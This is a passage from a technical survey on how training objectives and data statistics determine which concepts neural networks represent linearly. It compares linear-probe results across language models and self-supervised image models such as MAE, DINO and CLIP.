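| 0.64 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The first and last rows correspond to two common ways to label the same items. In the first row, the network predicts four numbers, one for each combination of shape and colour, such as "red square". In the last row, it predicts one number for shape and another for colour. Both sets of labels fully identify every item, but under the combination labels a red square and a blue square are unrelated classes, so shape ends up with even less parallelism than it had in the inputs.

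The objective therefore affects which concepts become linear by determining what the network has to predict. People who build a classifier can choose labels with a low $\nu_y$, while a language model's targets come from the text that follows. A mention of Moscow often follows "red square", but neither word makes one likely by itself, so the prediction depends on an interaction between the two. Yang and colleagues note that $\nu_y$ can be substantial in next-token prediction, where each target is a random draw from many possible continuations. Researchers can also change the targets without changing the type of objective, for instance by training a masked image model to predict another network's features instead of pixels.

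The formula assumes squared error, so it does not show whether a softmax or contrastive loss would give a different result with the same targets.

### Depth, starting weights and nonlinear functions

With $L$ hidden layers, the ratio of interaction to signal in the last hidden layer approaches $\nu_x^{1/(L+1)}\,\nu_y^{L/(L+1)}$ if all layers grow at the same rate. In the example with $\nu_x = 0.64$ and $\nu_y = 0.25$, increasing $L$ from 1 to 3 raises the final parallelism from 0.43 to 0.52, and adding more layers brings it closer to the targets' 0.6. Extra depth raises parallelism only if the targets have higher parallelism than the inputs.

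The starting weights affect how parallelism changes during training but not its final value. If the weights start small, the early exponential growth makes the signal much larger than the interaction, and parallelism comes close to 1 before falling to its final value. Smaller starting weights make this phase last longer, so a training run could end before parallelism starts to fall. Two models with identical data and targets might then differ in parallelism only because one trained for longer.

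Yang and colleagues checked these predictions by training small convolutional networks on pictures of red and blue cubes and spheres. Parallelism peaked higher in networks with smaller starting weights, finished higher in deeper networks, and rose from layer to layer within a network. Each comparison kept the targets fixed, so none tested the formula's main prediction, which is about the effect of the targets.

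Nonlinear functions weaken parallelism. Yang and colleagues prove that, in very wide networks, applying an S-shaped function or one from the ReLU family never increases the size of the parallelism. The S-shaped function otherwise leaves the formula roughly unchanged, while ReLU makes the inputs matter more and the targets less. Even with $\nu_y = 0$, a ReLU network in the balanced case they solve reaches a parallelism of 1 only if $\nu_x$ is at most 1, and its parallelism falls towards −1 as $\nu_x$ grows. This helps explain the difference Alleman and colleagues found between ReLU and tanh networks.

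Yang and colleagues tested this weakening in large models by replacing the nonlinear function in a single MLP with a linear one and measuring the activations just after it. In DINOv3, a self-distilled image model, the parallelism of shape rose or stayed the same in all 24 layers. In Gemma 4 E2B, a small language model from Google, they tested 18 translation concepts, such as English to Spanish, with 80 word pairs each. Average parallelism in the last layer rose from 0.207 to 0.242, and the accuracy of probes on unseen word pairs rose from 94.4% to 95.3%.

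In the unmodified Gemma model, too, probes detect the concept well despite low parallelism, although differences between individual words also lower the parallelism averaged over single word pairs. The two models differ in data, architecture and the concepts tested, so the results don't show how self-distillation compares with next-token prediction.

### How often facts appear in the training text

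Nobody can easily measure $\nu_x$ and $\nu_y$ for the text that trains a language model, but researchers can count how often words appear together. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, compared such counts with how linearly models represent factual relations. One relation links musicians to their instruments, so that the model should complete "Miles Davis plays the" with "trumpet". The researchers took the activation $s$ for the subject, "Miles Davis", from a middle layer, and the last-layer activation $o$ from which the model predicts the next word. They then looked for one matrix $W$ and one vector $b$ such that

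$$o \approx W s + b$$

for every musician. They estimated both from eight examples, using the derivative of $o$ with respect to $s$. This is a looser kind of linearity than a single direction, since the matrix can send each subject to a different place.

They tested the fit by using it to edit a subject's activation, for example to make the model predict that Miles Davis plays the guitar. A relation's causality score is the share of these edits that succeeded, and the researchers counted a score above 0.9 as almost perfectly linear. Across 24 relations, the score correlated strongly with how often the subject and object appeared together in the training data (0.82), and less strongly with the frequency of the subject alone (0.66) or the object alone (0.59).

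Relations in OLMo-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, consistently passed 0.9 once their subjects and objects had appeared together about 1,000 times on average. The threshold was about 2,000 in GPT-J, which has six billion parameters. The smaller OLMo-1B needed about 4,400, according to an earlier version of the study, *The Mutual Relationship between Corpus Frequency and Linear Representations in Language Models*. Three models are too few to establish that larger models need fewer examples.

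In the OLMo models, the thresholds held at every stage of training. Some relations were already linear after 41 billion tokens, about 2% of the total, because their subjects and objects had appeared together often enough. Lee and colleagues single out this work for studying the conditions under which linear representations form instead of adding another example or counterexample.

A model can also know a fact without representing it linearly. Given five examples in the prompt, OLMo-7B correctly named a star's constellation 84% of the time, yet only 44% of edits to that relation succeeded. Stars and their constellations appeared together about 21 times on average in the training data. Merullo and colleagues don't know how the model recalls these pairs.

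The study is correlational, and common relations, such as countries and their largest cities, may differ from rare ones in other ways, for instance by appearing in more regular phrases. Merullo and colleagues did not retrain a model with a fact made rarer or more common. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of experiment in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, though on a concept instead of a fact. They trained versions of OLMo-1B on different mixtures of clean and toxic text. As the share of toxic text rose, the linear representation of toxicity became less entangled with other concepts. The models also produced more toxic text before steering, but the toxicity was easier to remove by steering, and the steered models had a better balance between low toxicity and general ability.

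### Truth as a clue to the next word

A model can come to represent a concept linearly even if no word in the text names it, as long as the concept helps predict later text. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) proposes that this happens with truth because false statements tend to appear near other false statements. In a set of annotated news articles, about 2.1% of the events mentioned had definitely not happened. If these were scattered at random, two mentions from the same article would both be false 0.044% of the time. The actual figure was 0.09%, about twice as high.

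Ravfogel and colleagues built a small transformer and trained it on sequences of two facts, such as a city with its country followed by a person with their nationality. Either both facts were correct or both were random. A network that infers from the first fact whether the sequence is true can predict the second more accurately. With many possible answers, this reduces its average prediction loss by one bit if half the sequences are true, but by only 0.08 bits if 99% are. Even at 99%, the networks first memorised the facts and later began to separate true from false sequences linearly.

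In the simplest version, the network adds a vector for the answer it predicts and subtracts one for the answer in the text. If the statement is true, the two cancel and leave a shorter activation. A normalisation step then rescales all activations to the same length, which enlarges the other parts of the shorter one and makes the next prediction more confident. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that, in this network, a linear probe can separate true from false statements at the first answer with the normalisation step but not without it. The truth direction therefore depends on false statements clustering in the data, on a target that is easier to predict when the network tracks this clustering, and on the normalisation step.

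### Circles, curves and trees from word counts

Counts of which words appear together can also explain shapes that a single direction can't describe. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, begin with word vectors of the word2vec type. In such a model, the dot product of two words' vectors approximates

$$M_{ij} \approx \log \frac{P_{ij}}{P_i P_j}$$

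where $P_{ij}$ is the probability of finding words $i$ and $j$ close together, and $P_i$ and $P_j$ are their separate probabilities. The score is positive for words that appear together more often than chance would predict.

The key assumption is translation symmetry, which means that the score for two months depends only on the time between them. March and May, for instance, have the same score as August and October. An example with four seasons shows why this leads to a circle. Suppose a season has a score of 2 with itself, 1 with each neighbour and 0 with its opposite. The following vectors have these dot products.

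| Season | Vector |
|---|---|
| Winter | (1, 1, 0) |
| Spring | (1, 0, 1) |
| Summer | (1, −1, 0) |
| Autumn | (1, 0, −1) |

The first number is the same for every season, and the other two place the seasons evenly around a circle. Any other set of vectors with these dot products is a rotated or mirrored copy of this one. The step from winter to spring is (0, −1, 1) and the step from summer to autumn is (0, 1, −1). These steps point in opposite directions, so "one season later" has a parallelism of −1 between the two contexts.

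With twelve months there are more numbers, which form pairs of waves that repeat once a year, twice a year and so on. If scores fall exponentially with the time between months, the $n$th pair has an amplitude proportional to $1/\sqrt{1+\sigma^2\pi^2n^2}$, where $\sigma$ is the distance over which the scores fade, measured in half-years. At $\sigma = 1$, the second pair has about half the amplitude of the first. The first pair forms the circle, and the other pairs add ripples to it.

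Historical years don't repeat, so the same calculation gives an open, rippled curve. A linear probe can still recover the date, because a weighted sum of enough waves approximates a straight line. But the direction from one year to the next changes along the curve, so parallelism is below 1. The same reasoning applies to places on a map, with waves in two dimensions.

Karkada and colleagues found these shapes in word vectors computed from English Wikipedia and in the activations of Gemma 2 2B, an autoregressive model. The curve has small kinks at the years around the two world wars, which fits the theory because the many articles on those wars break the symmetry.

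The months still formed a circle after the statistics on how often they appear together were removed, with 1,000 dimensions kept for a vocabulary of 25,000 words. This is because many other words are seasonal. For example, "ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August". Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to restore the order of the months, but number words such as "one" and "two" did not restore it.

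In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) apply the method to nested categories. They measured distances between words in WordNet, a database in which "bird" sits below "animal" and "animal" below "organism", and found that the average score for a pair of words falls roughly exponentially with the distance between them. For example, if each of the words "flower", "tree", "bird" and "fish" has a score of 2 with itself, 1 with its closest relative and 0.25 with the other two, the direction that separates plants from animals accounts for 2.5 units of variation. The directions that separate flowers from trees and birds from fish account for 1 unit each. Nava and Wyart prove that in larger category trees, too, the directions that make broad splits account for more variation than those that make finer ones.

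Nava and Wyart found this order in word2vec-type vectors and in the output vectors of Gemma 2B, for trees sampled from many parts of WordNet. Park and other researchers had noticed that the step from a category to one of its members, such as from "animal" to "bird", is nearly orthogonal to the direction for the category. They explained this by arguing that a model should be able to change which animal it writes about while still writing about an animal. Nava and Wyart got almost the same near-orthogonality from a formula for the scores alone, so finding it in a model is not evidence that the model needs it for this purpose. Their study left out words with several meanings and covered only output vectors, which, unlike activations, don't vary with context.

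### When the same data give different results

Karkada and colleagues conclude that the geometry of representations depends largely on the data, whatever the task or architecture. The similar shapes found in word vectors and in Gemma support this view. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) got more mixed results in *Convergent Evolution*, where they trained several kinds of network on the same ten billion tokens of text and studied the input vectors for the numbers 0 to 999.

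In every network, these vectors had a pattern that repeats every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. Even a plain list of how often each number occurs in the text has this pattern. To test whether the pattern was useful, Fu and colleagues trained linear probes to recover a number's last digit. They scored the probes on a scale where 0 means no better than guessing and 100 means perfect.

| Model | Score for the last digit |
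|---|---|
| Transformer, Muon optimiser | 85 |
| Transformer, AdamW optimiser | 72 |
| word2vec | 29 |
| LSTM, an older recurrent network | About 0 |

The LSTM had a stronger repeating pattern than the transformer, but its vectors for numbers with the same last digit varied so much that the ten groups overlapped. The LSTM could separate the groups once it had residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output. Switching the optimiser, the rule that turns the loss into weight updates, from AdamW to Muon helped the transformer but slightly hurt another architecture, Mamba-2.

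The data also mattered. The transformer's score fell from 85 to 29 when Fu and colleagues swapped the numbers in each text with those from another text, and to about 0 when they replaced every number with a random one drawn at the original frequencies. The repeating pattern remained after both changes.

They also trained transformers on addition alone, where changing how numbers were split into tokens changed what the network had to predict. When long numbers were split into three-digit tokens, the network had to predict each part of the sum modulo 1,000, and the last digit became almost perfectly readable with either optimiser. When every number fitted into one token, probes for the last digit stayed near chance, and the patterns in the vectors varied with the optimiser and the random starting weights.

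*The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (2025) reports a similar split in how much a token for something in the surroundings helps a model predict the matching word. In transformers and Mamba-2, this benefit at first followed how often the two appeared together, but later gains did not. In LSTMs, the benefit barely grew, and it followed these counts more and more closely.

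These studies give strong evidence that data matter, since changing the data changed the result under a fixed architecture and objective. They give much weaker evidence that the objective doesn't matter, because none of them changed it while holding everything else constant. Merullo and colleagues studied only autoregressive models. Fu and colleagues' transformer and word2vec differ in both objective and architecture, so the gap between 85 and 29 could come from either. Karkada and colleagues found a similar map of US states in EmbeddingGemma, a model that turns whole texts into vectors, but it derives from an autoregressive model, Gemma 3, and may have inherited the map.

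The word counts also depend on the objective, which defines when two words count as appearing together. Karkada and colleagues count two words as appearing together if they are within 16 words of each other, in either order. Their score $\log(P_{ij}/P_iP_j)$ is also the optimal InfoNCE score for such pairs, so a contrastive loss on the same pairs would push the dot products toward the same values. An objective that pairs different things would give the model different statistics to learn from the same data. In a contrastive image model, for instance, the augmentations determine which crops can form a pair.

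## Image models: contrastive, self-distilled and masked training compared

Image models come closest to a controlled test of the objective's effect, because researchers have trained the same architecture on the same photographs with several objectives. They usually use ImageNet, a collection of about 1.28 million images in 1,000 classes, and ViT-B, an image transformer with 12 layers and 768 numbers per activation. Pretraining ignores the class labels. Researchers then freeze the network and fit a linear probe to predict the class from the last layer.

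### Linear probes against full fine-tuning

*Stare at What You See* (Xue, Gao and colleagues, 2022) collects the published probe accuracies for ViT-B. The table lists them beside the accuracy after full fine-tuning, which uses the labels to adjust every weight in the network.

| Model | What it learns to match or predict | Linear probe | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v3 (contrastive) | Another view of the image, against negatives | 76.7% | 83.2% |
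| DINO (self-distilled) | A teacher's output on another view | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| MAE (masked) | The pixels of hidden patches | 68.0% | 83.6% |
| BEiT (masked) | A code for each hidden patch | 56.7% | 83.2% |

BEiT's codes come from a separate network, part of OpenAI's image generator DALL-E, that represents each patch as one entry in a fixed vocabulary. MAE is the standard masked autoencoder.

The masked models score 9 to 21 points below the other two under a linear probe, but all four are within a point of each other after fine-tuning. In ViT-L (24 layers, 1,024 numbers per activation), MAE scores 85.9% after fine-tuning, compared with 84.1% for MoCo v3. A low probe score therefore doesn't mean that the network learned little about the classes in pretraining.

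The published figures come from different laboratories, which used different probe settings and trained their models for between 300 and 1,600 passes through the data. In *Objectives Matter*, Shekhar, Bordes and colleagues (2023) removed some of these differences by probing three ViT-B models and searching widely for the best probe settings for each. DINO reached 77.8%, MoCo v3 76.3% and MAE 67.7%, so differences in how laboratories fit their probes do not explain MAE's lower score. The models still differed in augmentation and training length.

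Shekhar and colleagues also compared whole layers using centred kernel alignment, a score of how similarly two networks arrange the same inputs. MoCo v3 and DINO were very similar except in their last few layers, while MAE differed from both from the early layers onward. A transformer and a convolutional network both trained to match views were more alike than two transformers, one trained to match views and the other trained by reconstruction. This is good evidence that the objective affects the overall arrangement more than the architecture does, but the score doesn't show which concepts are represented linearly.

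### Where MAE keeps class information

Some of MAE's class information is in its earlier layers. When Shekhar and colleagues trained a linear probe on activations from all 12 layers, MAE's accuracy rose from 67.7% to 70.1%, while DINO's and MoCo v3's fell by about half a point. Some of the information is also encoded non-linearly. Replacing the linear probe with a three-layer network added 1.3 points for MAE, while extra layers added less than half a point for the other two. Both of MAE's gains are small compared with the gap of about ten points between it and the other models.

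Fine-tuning part of the network makes a much bigger difference. In *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, fine-tuning only the last of ViT-L's 24 layers raised MAE's accuracy from 73.5% to 81.0%, and fine-tuning only the MLP in that layer raised it to 79.1%. MoCo v3 had a higher linear-probe score than MAE, but MAE was more accurate when at least one layer was fine-tuned. MAE's features evidently contained most of the information a classifier needs, but it took a non-linear step to make that information linearly readable.

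Park, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *What Do Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Learn?*, probed every layer of MoCo v3 and of SimMIM, a masked model that predicts pixels. SimMIM had higher probe accuracy in the early layers, but its accuracy fell towards the end of the network, while MoCo v3's kept rising. SimMIM has only a small prediction module after the main network, so its last layers have to do much of the conversion from abstract information back into pixels. Even its best layer had lower accuracy than MoCo v3's best.

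MAE has a separate decoder for this work, and the decoder's size affects what a probe can read from the encoder. In ViT-L, a decoder with one layer gave a probe accuracy of 65.5%, and one with eight layers gave 73.5%. Fine-tuned accuracy hardly changed. Other design choices had similar effects:

| Change to MAE's training (ViT-L) | Linear probe | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Standard settings | 73.5% | 84.9% |
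| One decoder layer instead of eight | 65.5% | 84.8% |
| Placeholders for hidden patches fed to the encoder | 59.6% | 84.2% |
| No random cropping or mirroring | 65.7% | 84.0% |

Every row uses the same pixel loss, but the probe scores vary by 14 points, which is more than the gap between MAE and DINO in ViT-B. BEiT and SimMIM both feed placeholders to the main network and have small prediction modules, which probably explains much of why they score lower than MAE. A low probe score for one masked model is therefore weak evidence about masked training in general.

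### What matching two views adds

Shekhar and colleagues studied which details a network discards when it is trained to match two views of an image. They trained an image generator to recreate each photograph from a single activation. Details that stay the same across many images generated from the same activation must be present in it, and details that vary are probably missing. Images generated from DINO and MoCo v3 activations showed the object facing either way, whereas those from MAE always kept the original orientation.

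MAE's standard training also mirrors photographs at random, but the pixels it has to predict are mirrored too, so it still has to represent which way the object faces. Mirroring removes this information only when the objective also requires the representations of the original and mirrored images to match. Insensitivity to orientation helps a linear probe for ImageNet classes, because a class usually contains objects facing both ways. After fine-tuning on class labels, MAE was insensitive to orientation too. Its layers had become much more like those of pretrained MoCo v3, and adding earlier layers no longer improved the probe.

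Contrastive and masked training also favour different visual cues. Park, Kim and colleagues tested probes on photographs with the textures replaced but the shapes unchanged. The contrastive model MoCo v3 relied more on shape than the masked model SimMIM, which relied more on texture. In MoCo v3's later layers, attention from every patch picked out nearly the same object outline, which made the patch representations within an image more alike and different images easier to tell apart.

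This uniformity is a disadvantage when a task depends on location. Shekhar and colleagues trained object detectors on frozen networks and scored them by average precision, which rewards finding objects and outlining them accurately. MAE scored 30.3 and MoCo v3 scored 28.8. The difference came from small objects, where MAE led by 18.7 to 15.5. DINO initially beat both, but when it was retrained without the small crops it uses as extra views, its score fell to 30.0, just below MAE's.

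A network can have both sets of strengths. Park, Kim and colleagues trained ViT-B on a weighted sum of the two losses,

$$L = (1-\lambda)L_{\text{masked}} + \lambda L_{\text{contrastive}}$$

and found mixtures that beat both pure objectives under linear probing and under fine-tuning. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the early layers behaved like those of a masked model and the later layers like those of a contrastive one.

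### Masked models that predict features instead of pixels

Masked models no longer have low probe scores when they predict features from CLIP instead of pixels, as several later models do. CLIP is a pair of networks, one for images and one for text, that OpenAI trained with a contrastive loss to match images with their captions. Because captions mostly describe objects and their properties, CLIP's image features capture far more of an image's meaning than pixels do.

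The ViT-B results that Xue and colleagues collected show how much this matters:

| Model | Target | Share of image hidden | Linear probe | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEiT | DALL-E codes | 40% | 56.7% | 83.2% |
| MAE | Pixels | 75% | 68.0% | 83.6% |
| MVP | CLIP features | 40% | 75.4% | 84.4% |
| MILAN | CLIP features | 75% | 78.9% | 85.4% |
| BEiT v2 | Codes derived from CLIP features | 40% | 80.1% | 85.0% |
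| MaskAlign | CLIP features | 70% | 79.9% | 85.4% |
| FD-CLIP | CLIP features | 0% | 80.3% | 84.9% |

The training target evidently affects linear readability more than masking does. BEiT and BEiT v2 hide the same share of the image and both predict codes, but their probe scores are 23 points apart. MaskAlign (Xue et al.) receives 30% of the patches and, instead of reconstructing the image, learns to match the features that CLIP computes for those patches from the whole image. FD-CLIP learns to reproduce CLIP's features without masking and has the highest probe score in the table.

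Turning the target into discrete codes does not have the same effect. Replacing MAE's pixel target with DALL-E codes and a softmax loss lowered the probe accuracy for ViT-L from 73.5% to 71.6%. DALL-E's codes are used to reconstruct the image, so predicting them still rewards information about local appearance. The result fits Yang and colleagues' formula for a linear network, in which the structure of the targets carries over to the hidden layer, though that formula doesn't strictly apply to these models.

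CLIP is a contrastive model that learned from captions MAE never saw, so its students may inherit a linear arrangement that contrastive training or the captions produced. The table therefore shows that masked training is compatible with high linear readability, but not that it would produce such features without a teacher. Shekhar and colleagues studied masked Siamese networks, which hide patches but learn by matching views instead of rebuilding pixels. The activations and predictions of these networks resembled those of DINO and MoCo v3 more than those of MAE, so hiding patches is not what sets MAE apart.

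### Reading depth from frozen image models

Tests that use class labels favour models that ignore location, so it is useful to test geometry as well. *Understanding Geometric Representations in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers via Subspace Intervention* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested how well frozen ViT-L models encode the distance from the camera to each part of an indoor scene. It compared DINOv2, a successor to DINO, with MAE and with iBOT, a hybrid that matches views and predicts its teacher's outputs for hidden patches.

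Their main metric is the share of pixels for which the predicted depth $\hat d$ is within a factor of 1.25 of the true depth $d$:

$$\max\left(\frac{\hat d}{d}, \frac{d}{\hat d}\right) < 1.25$$

For a wall 2 metres away, any prediction between 1.6 and 2.5 metres counts as correct.

The researchers concatenated activations from four layers of each model and passed them to a linear probe, a small MLP and a larger decoder. The probe and the MLP processed each patch separately, while the decoder could also combine information from different patches.

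| Model | Linear probe | MLP on each patch | Full decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.916 | 0.933 | 0.948 |
| iBOT | 0.820 | 0.838 | 0.852 |
| MAE | 0.603 | 0.639 | 0.702 |

MAE gained 0.036 from the MLP and another 0.063 from the full decoder, while DINOv2 gained less than 0.02 at each step. Zhou and colleagues conclude that MAE spreads geometric information over many patches, whereas DINOv2 makes it linearly available in each one.

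The linear probe's limits explain only a small part of DINOv2's lead over MAE on depth. The lead is 0.312 with the linear probe and 0.246 with the full decoder, so about four-fifths of it remains with a decoder that is non-linear and can combine patches. Either MAE's activations contain less information about depth or they hold it in a form that even this decoder can't use.

Zhou and colleagues then asked how many directions the linear probe needs. They used singular value decomposition to break the probe's weights into perpendicular directions ranked by importance, and kept only the part of the activations that lies along the top $k$. With $k = 32$, MAE kept over 98% of its linear-probe accuracy, while DINOv2 needed at least 64 directions before its accuracy leveled off. Accuracy fell below 0.18 when they instead kept random directions or only the directions outside the top $k$.

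These figures complicate the claim that MAE spreads geometric information over more directions. MAE needs fewer directions to reach its best performance, but that performance is low, and Zhou and colleagues suggest that only coarse depth is linearly available in MAE. When layers were tested individually, however, keeping only eight directions worked nearly as well as using the full activation in DINOv2's first 11 layers, but reduced MAE's accuracy throughout the network.

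Probe results also depend on the layer. In DINOv2, linear probes worked best at layer 18 for surface orientation, layer 21 for depth, and layer 24, the last, for object type. A study that probed only the last layer would underestimate how much geometry the model represents linearly.

These models differ in training data as well as objective. The public DINOv2 models learned from about 142 million images, over a hundred times as many as the standard MAE, and their training includes a masked-patch loss like iBOT's. The results are therefore a more reliable comparison of the three models than of their objectives.

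### Do image embeddings add up from concept parts?

Since probes can succeed without parallelism, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, used a stricter test. They asked whether an embedding, the single vector that a model produces for a whole image, is a sum of one part per concept:

$$z \approx u_{\text{shape}} + u_{\text{colour}} + u_{\text{size}} + \dots$$

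If each embedding were exactly the sum of its parts, every concept would have a parallelism of 1. The researchers estimated each part by averaging the embeddings of all images that share a value, such as all red images. They then calculated $R^2$, the share of the variation between embeddings that these sums explain.

A moderate $R^2$ can hide strong interactions between concepts, as in the earlier example with shape, colour and their product. Each of the three numbers contributes one unit of variation, and a sum of shape and colour parts explains only the first two. $R^2$ is therefore 0.67, even though the parallelism of shape is 0.

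Uselis, Dittadi and Oh tested CLIP, SigLIP (a similar model with a different contrastive loss) and several versions of DINO on image sets containing every combination of properties such as shape, colour, size and position. Before calculating $R^2$, they kept only the directions used by linear probes and rescaled the data so that a few dominant directions could not inflate the score. $R^2$ was 0.4 to 0.6 for the trained models and 0.12 to 0.42 for random baselines. Scores were similar across the model families, even though CLIP learned from captions and DINO from images alone. They did not test MAE or other models that predict pixels.

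Directions for different concepts were also close to perpendicular in trained models, with an average similarity of 0.09 to 0.12, compared with 0.32 in an untrained one. Directions for the same concept had an average similarity of about 0.53 to 0.55, which is much too low for them to be a single shared direction.

Additivity matters for probes that must work on unfamiliar combinations. When probes were trained on 10% of the possible combinations, models with a higher $R^2$ had higher accuracy on unseen ones. This is a correlation across ready-made models, but a theorem in the same paper gives a reason to expect it. For yes-or-no concepts, if linear probes trained on any sufficiently informative subset of combinations classify all the others correctly, and assign the same probabilities whichever subset they were trained on, then the embeddings must be exact sums of concept parts, with perpendicular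 directions for different concepts. The requirement of identical probabilities is very strict, so real models can generalise fairly well without meeting it.

### Binding attributes to objects

If the embedding of a scene with several objects is the sum of the objects' vectors, a perfectly additive representation loses which colour belongs to which shape. With the vectors from the same example, a red square and a blue circle give (1, 1, 1) + (−1, −1, 1) = (0, 0, 2), while a blue square and a red circle give (1, −1, −1) + (−1, 1, −1) = (0, 0, −2). Only the third number, the product of shape and colour, distinguishes the two scenes. Removing it would raise the parallelism of shape to 1 but make the two embeddings identical.

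CLIP is bad at binding, the task of tracking which attribute belongs to which object. In *Is CLIP ideal?* (Kang, Song and colleagues, 2025), two versions of CLIP chose the right description of simple coloured shapes 22% and 20% of the time, and SigLIP did so 13% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. The two CLIP versions did better on a test with natural objects and their colours, scoring 71% and 63% when guessing would give 50%.

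Kang and colleagues argue that no model of this type can solve the problem, because comparing single vectors by their cosine makes it impossible. Their proof first shows that the embedding of a two-object image should point along the sum of the two objects' embeddings. It then treats a red car as mostly the car vector plus a multiple of the vector for "red", and a black ball in the same way. Apart from a scaling factor, the scene becomes

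$$(1-\delta)(\text{car} + \text{ball}) + p\,\text{red} + q\,\text{black}$$

where $\delta$, $p$ and $q$ are constants. A black car and a red ball give exactly the same sum.

The conclusion depends on the assumption that a colour contributes the same vector to every object, apart from random noise, but a network could also add a vector specific to the pair "red car", like the third number in the toy example. The first step is also questionable, because the proof requires the embedding to maximise a particular sum of similarities. This is stronger than Kang and colleagues' stated condition, that an image be closer to descriptions of the objects in it than to descriptions of others.

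In *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026) tried to rebuild CLIP's embedding of each two-object scene, either from one vector per object or from separate vectors for the objects' properties. The table gives $R^2$ when the vectors can also depend on an object's position in the scene.

| Encoder | Sum of object vectors | Sum of concept vectors |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, text | 0.92 | 0.84 |
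| CLIP, images | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| Untrained, text | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| Untrained, images | 0.53 | 0.34 |

Additivity holds well for objects and less well for their properties. For images, it depends heavily on position. When each property has a single vector regardless of position, $R^2$ for CLIP's image encoder falls from 0.71 to 0.30. Some additivity comes from the architecture and the inputs rather than the training objective, since the untrained networks are also partly additive.

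The binding information is in the part of the embeddings that the concept vectors can't explain. After the researchers subtracted the concept vectors, newly trained probes could hardly identify individual properties, but they still identified complete objects, such as "red cube", with 99% accuracy from text embeddings and 85% from image embeddings. Subtracting the object vectors instead reduced these accuracies to 4% and 1%. CLIP's embeddings of the two differently paired scenes therefore differ, contrary to what Kang and colleagues' proof implies.

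CLIP still fails to match images with captions because its two encoders don't combine properties by a common rule. Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh trained small networks to predict CLIP's embeddings from a list of the properties in each scene, then tested them on objects left out of training. The predicted embeddings usually contained the right properties, but for images they identified the right objects less than 20% of the time. DINOv2 did worse than CLIP on this test, so the problem also occurs without caption training.

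Pairs of encoders were then trained from scratch on synthetic scenes with a contrastive loss. Like CLIP, these models represent each input as one vector and compare vectors by their cosine. With 400 possible objects, the models had to be trained on about half of them before they could reliably recognise the rest. With 125,000 possible objects, accuracy on unseen ones jumped from below chance to nearly perfect as the share seen in training rose from 30% to 40%. Neither contrastive training nor cosine similarity therefore rules out binding.

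The successful models had embeddings close to a sum plus a product:

$$z \approx u_{\text{red}} + u_{\text{square}} + u_{\text{blue}} + u_{\text{circle}} + v_{\text{red}} \odot v_{\text{square}} \odot v_{\text{blue}} \odot v_{\text{circle}}$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies vectors entry by entry, and each $v$ also depends on whether the property belongs to the first or second object. Across about 500 models, those that recognised unseen objects more accurately also fitted this formula better. The additive terms alone were enough to recognise properties but not objects. The same formula, fitted to CLIP and DINOv2, recovered the properties but almost none of the objects.

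The synthetic models were also trained on a different matching task from CLIP's. Their second encoder received single objects or properties, such as "red square" or "red", so the loss directly rewarded encoding which properties belonged together. CLIP learns from whole captions, and a random set of captions seldom includes one that differs from the correct caption only in which object has which colour. Adding such captions as negatives has had mixed results. NegCLIP, which was fine-tuned this way, scored 72% on a test of attributes in natural images, compared with 61% for CLIP, but only 22% on the simple coloured shapes.

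## Language models: masked, autoregressive and diffusion training compared

Text makes it easy to change a network's target without changing its inputs, much as the switch from pixels to CLIP features did for images. In *How does the pre-training objective affect what large language models learn*, Alajrami and Aletras (2022) trained a separate version of BERT-base on each of five tasks, some of which look useless for learning language. BERT-base is a masked language model from Google with 12 layers and 768 numbers per activation. Every version trained on the same 2.7 billion tokens of books and Wikipedia.

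### Predicting character codes instead of words

In the standard task, the model predicted hidden words. In the second, it predicted only the first character of each hidden word. In the third, it predicted the remainder when the sum of the word's numerical character codes is divided by five. In the fourth, it predicted a class from 0 to 4 that the researchers had assigned at random. In the fifth, the researchers hid no words but moved some and replaced others, and the model had to detect which ones.

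Alajrami and Aletras then trained probes for nine properties of sentences. The table shows the results for four of them at each model's best layer. Each property has two possible answers, so guessing gives about 50% accuracy. The figures for the untrained network come from earlier work.

| Target in pretraining | Tense of the main verb | Number of the subject | Two neighbouring words swapped | One word replaced |
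|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden word | 88.5% | 87.4% | 86.5% | 61.7% |
| Moved or replaced words | 87.8% | 88.7% | 91.3% | 59.6% |
| First character | 86.0% | 88.9% | 85.0% | 56.5% |
| Character-code remainder | 88.7% | 89.1% | 82.7% | 54.0% |
| Random class | 72.1% | 74.3% | 68.9% | 50.4% |
| None (untrained) | 63.8% | 67.4% | 50.1% | 50.6% |

Predicting character codes worked as well for tense as predicting words. This is less strange than it looks. The codes of "walks" add up to 546, which leaves a remainder of 1, and those of "walked" add up to 632, which leaves 2. If $c(w)$ is the remainder for word $w$, the probability of remainder $v$ is

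$$p(v \mid x) = \sum_{w:\,c(w)=v} p(w \mid x)$$

A model that can tell from context that the missing verb is in the past tense can therefore predict the remainder better. The best way to predict this target depends on knowing which words fit the gap, even though the target looks meaningless to a person.

The probes were small MLPs that read the activation of a special token at the start of each sentence. Because the probes were not linear, the results show that the models held similar amounts of information about tense, but not that any of them represented tense as a direction. The softmax theory gives a reason to expect the models to differ on this. Five classes have only four independent differences between their output vectors, so the character-code loss constrains at most four of the 768 dimensions in the last layer, while a loss over a vocabulary of thousands of words can constrain all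 of them. A linear probe might therefore separate these two models where an MLP does not, but Alajrami and Aletras did not test this.

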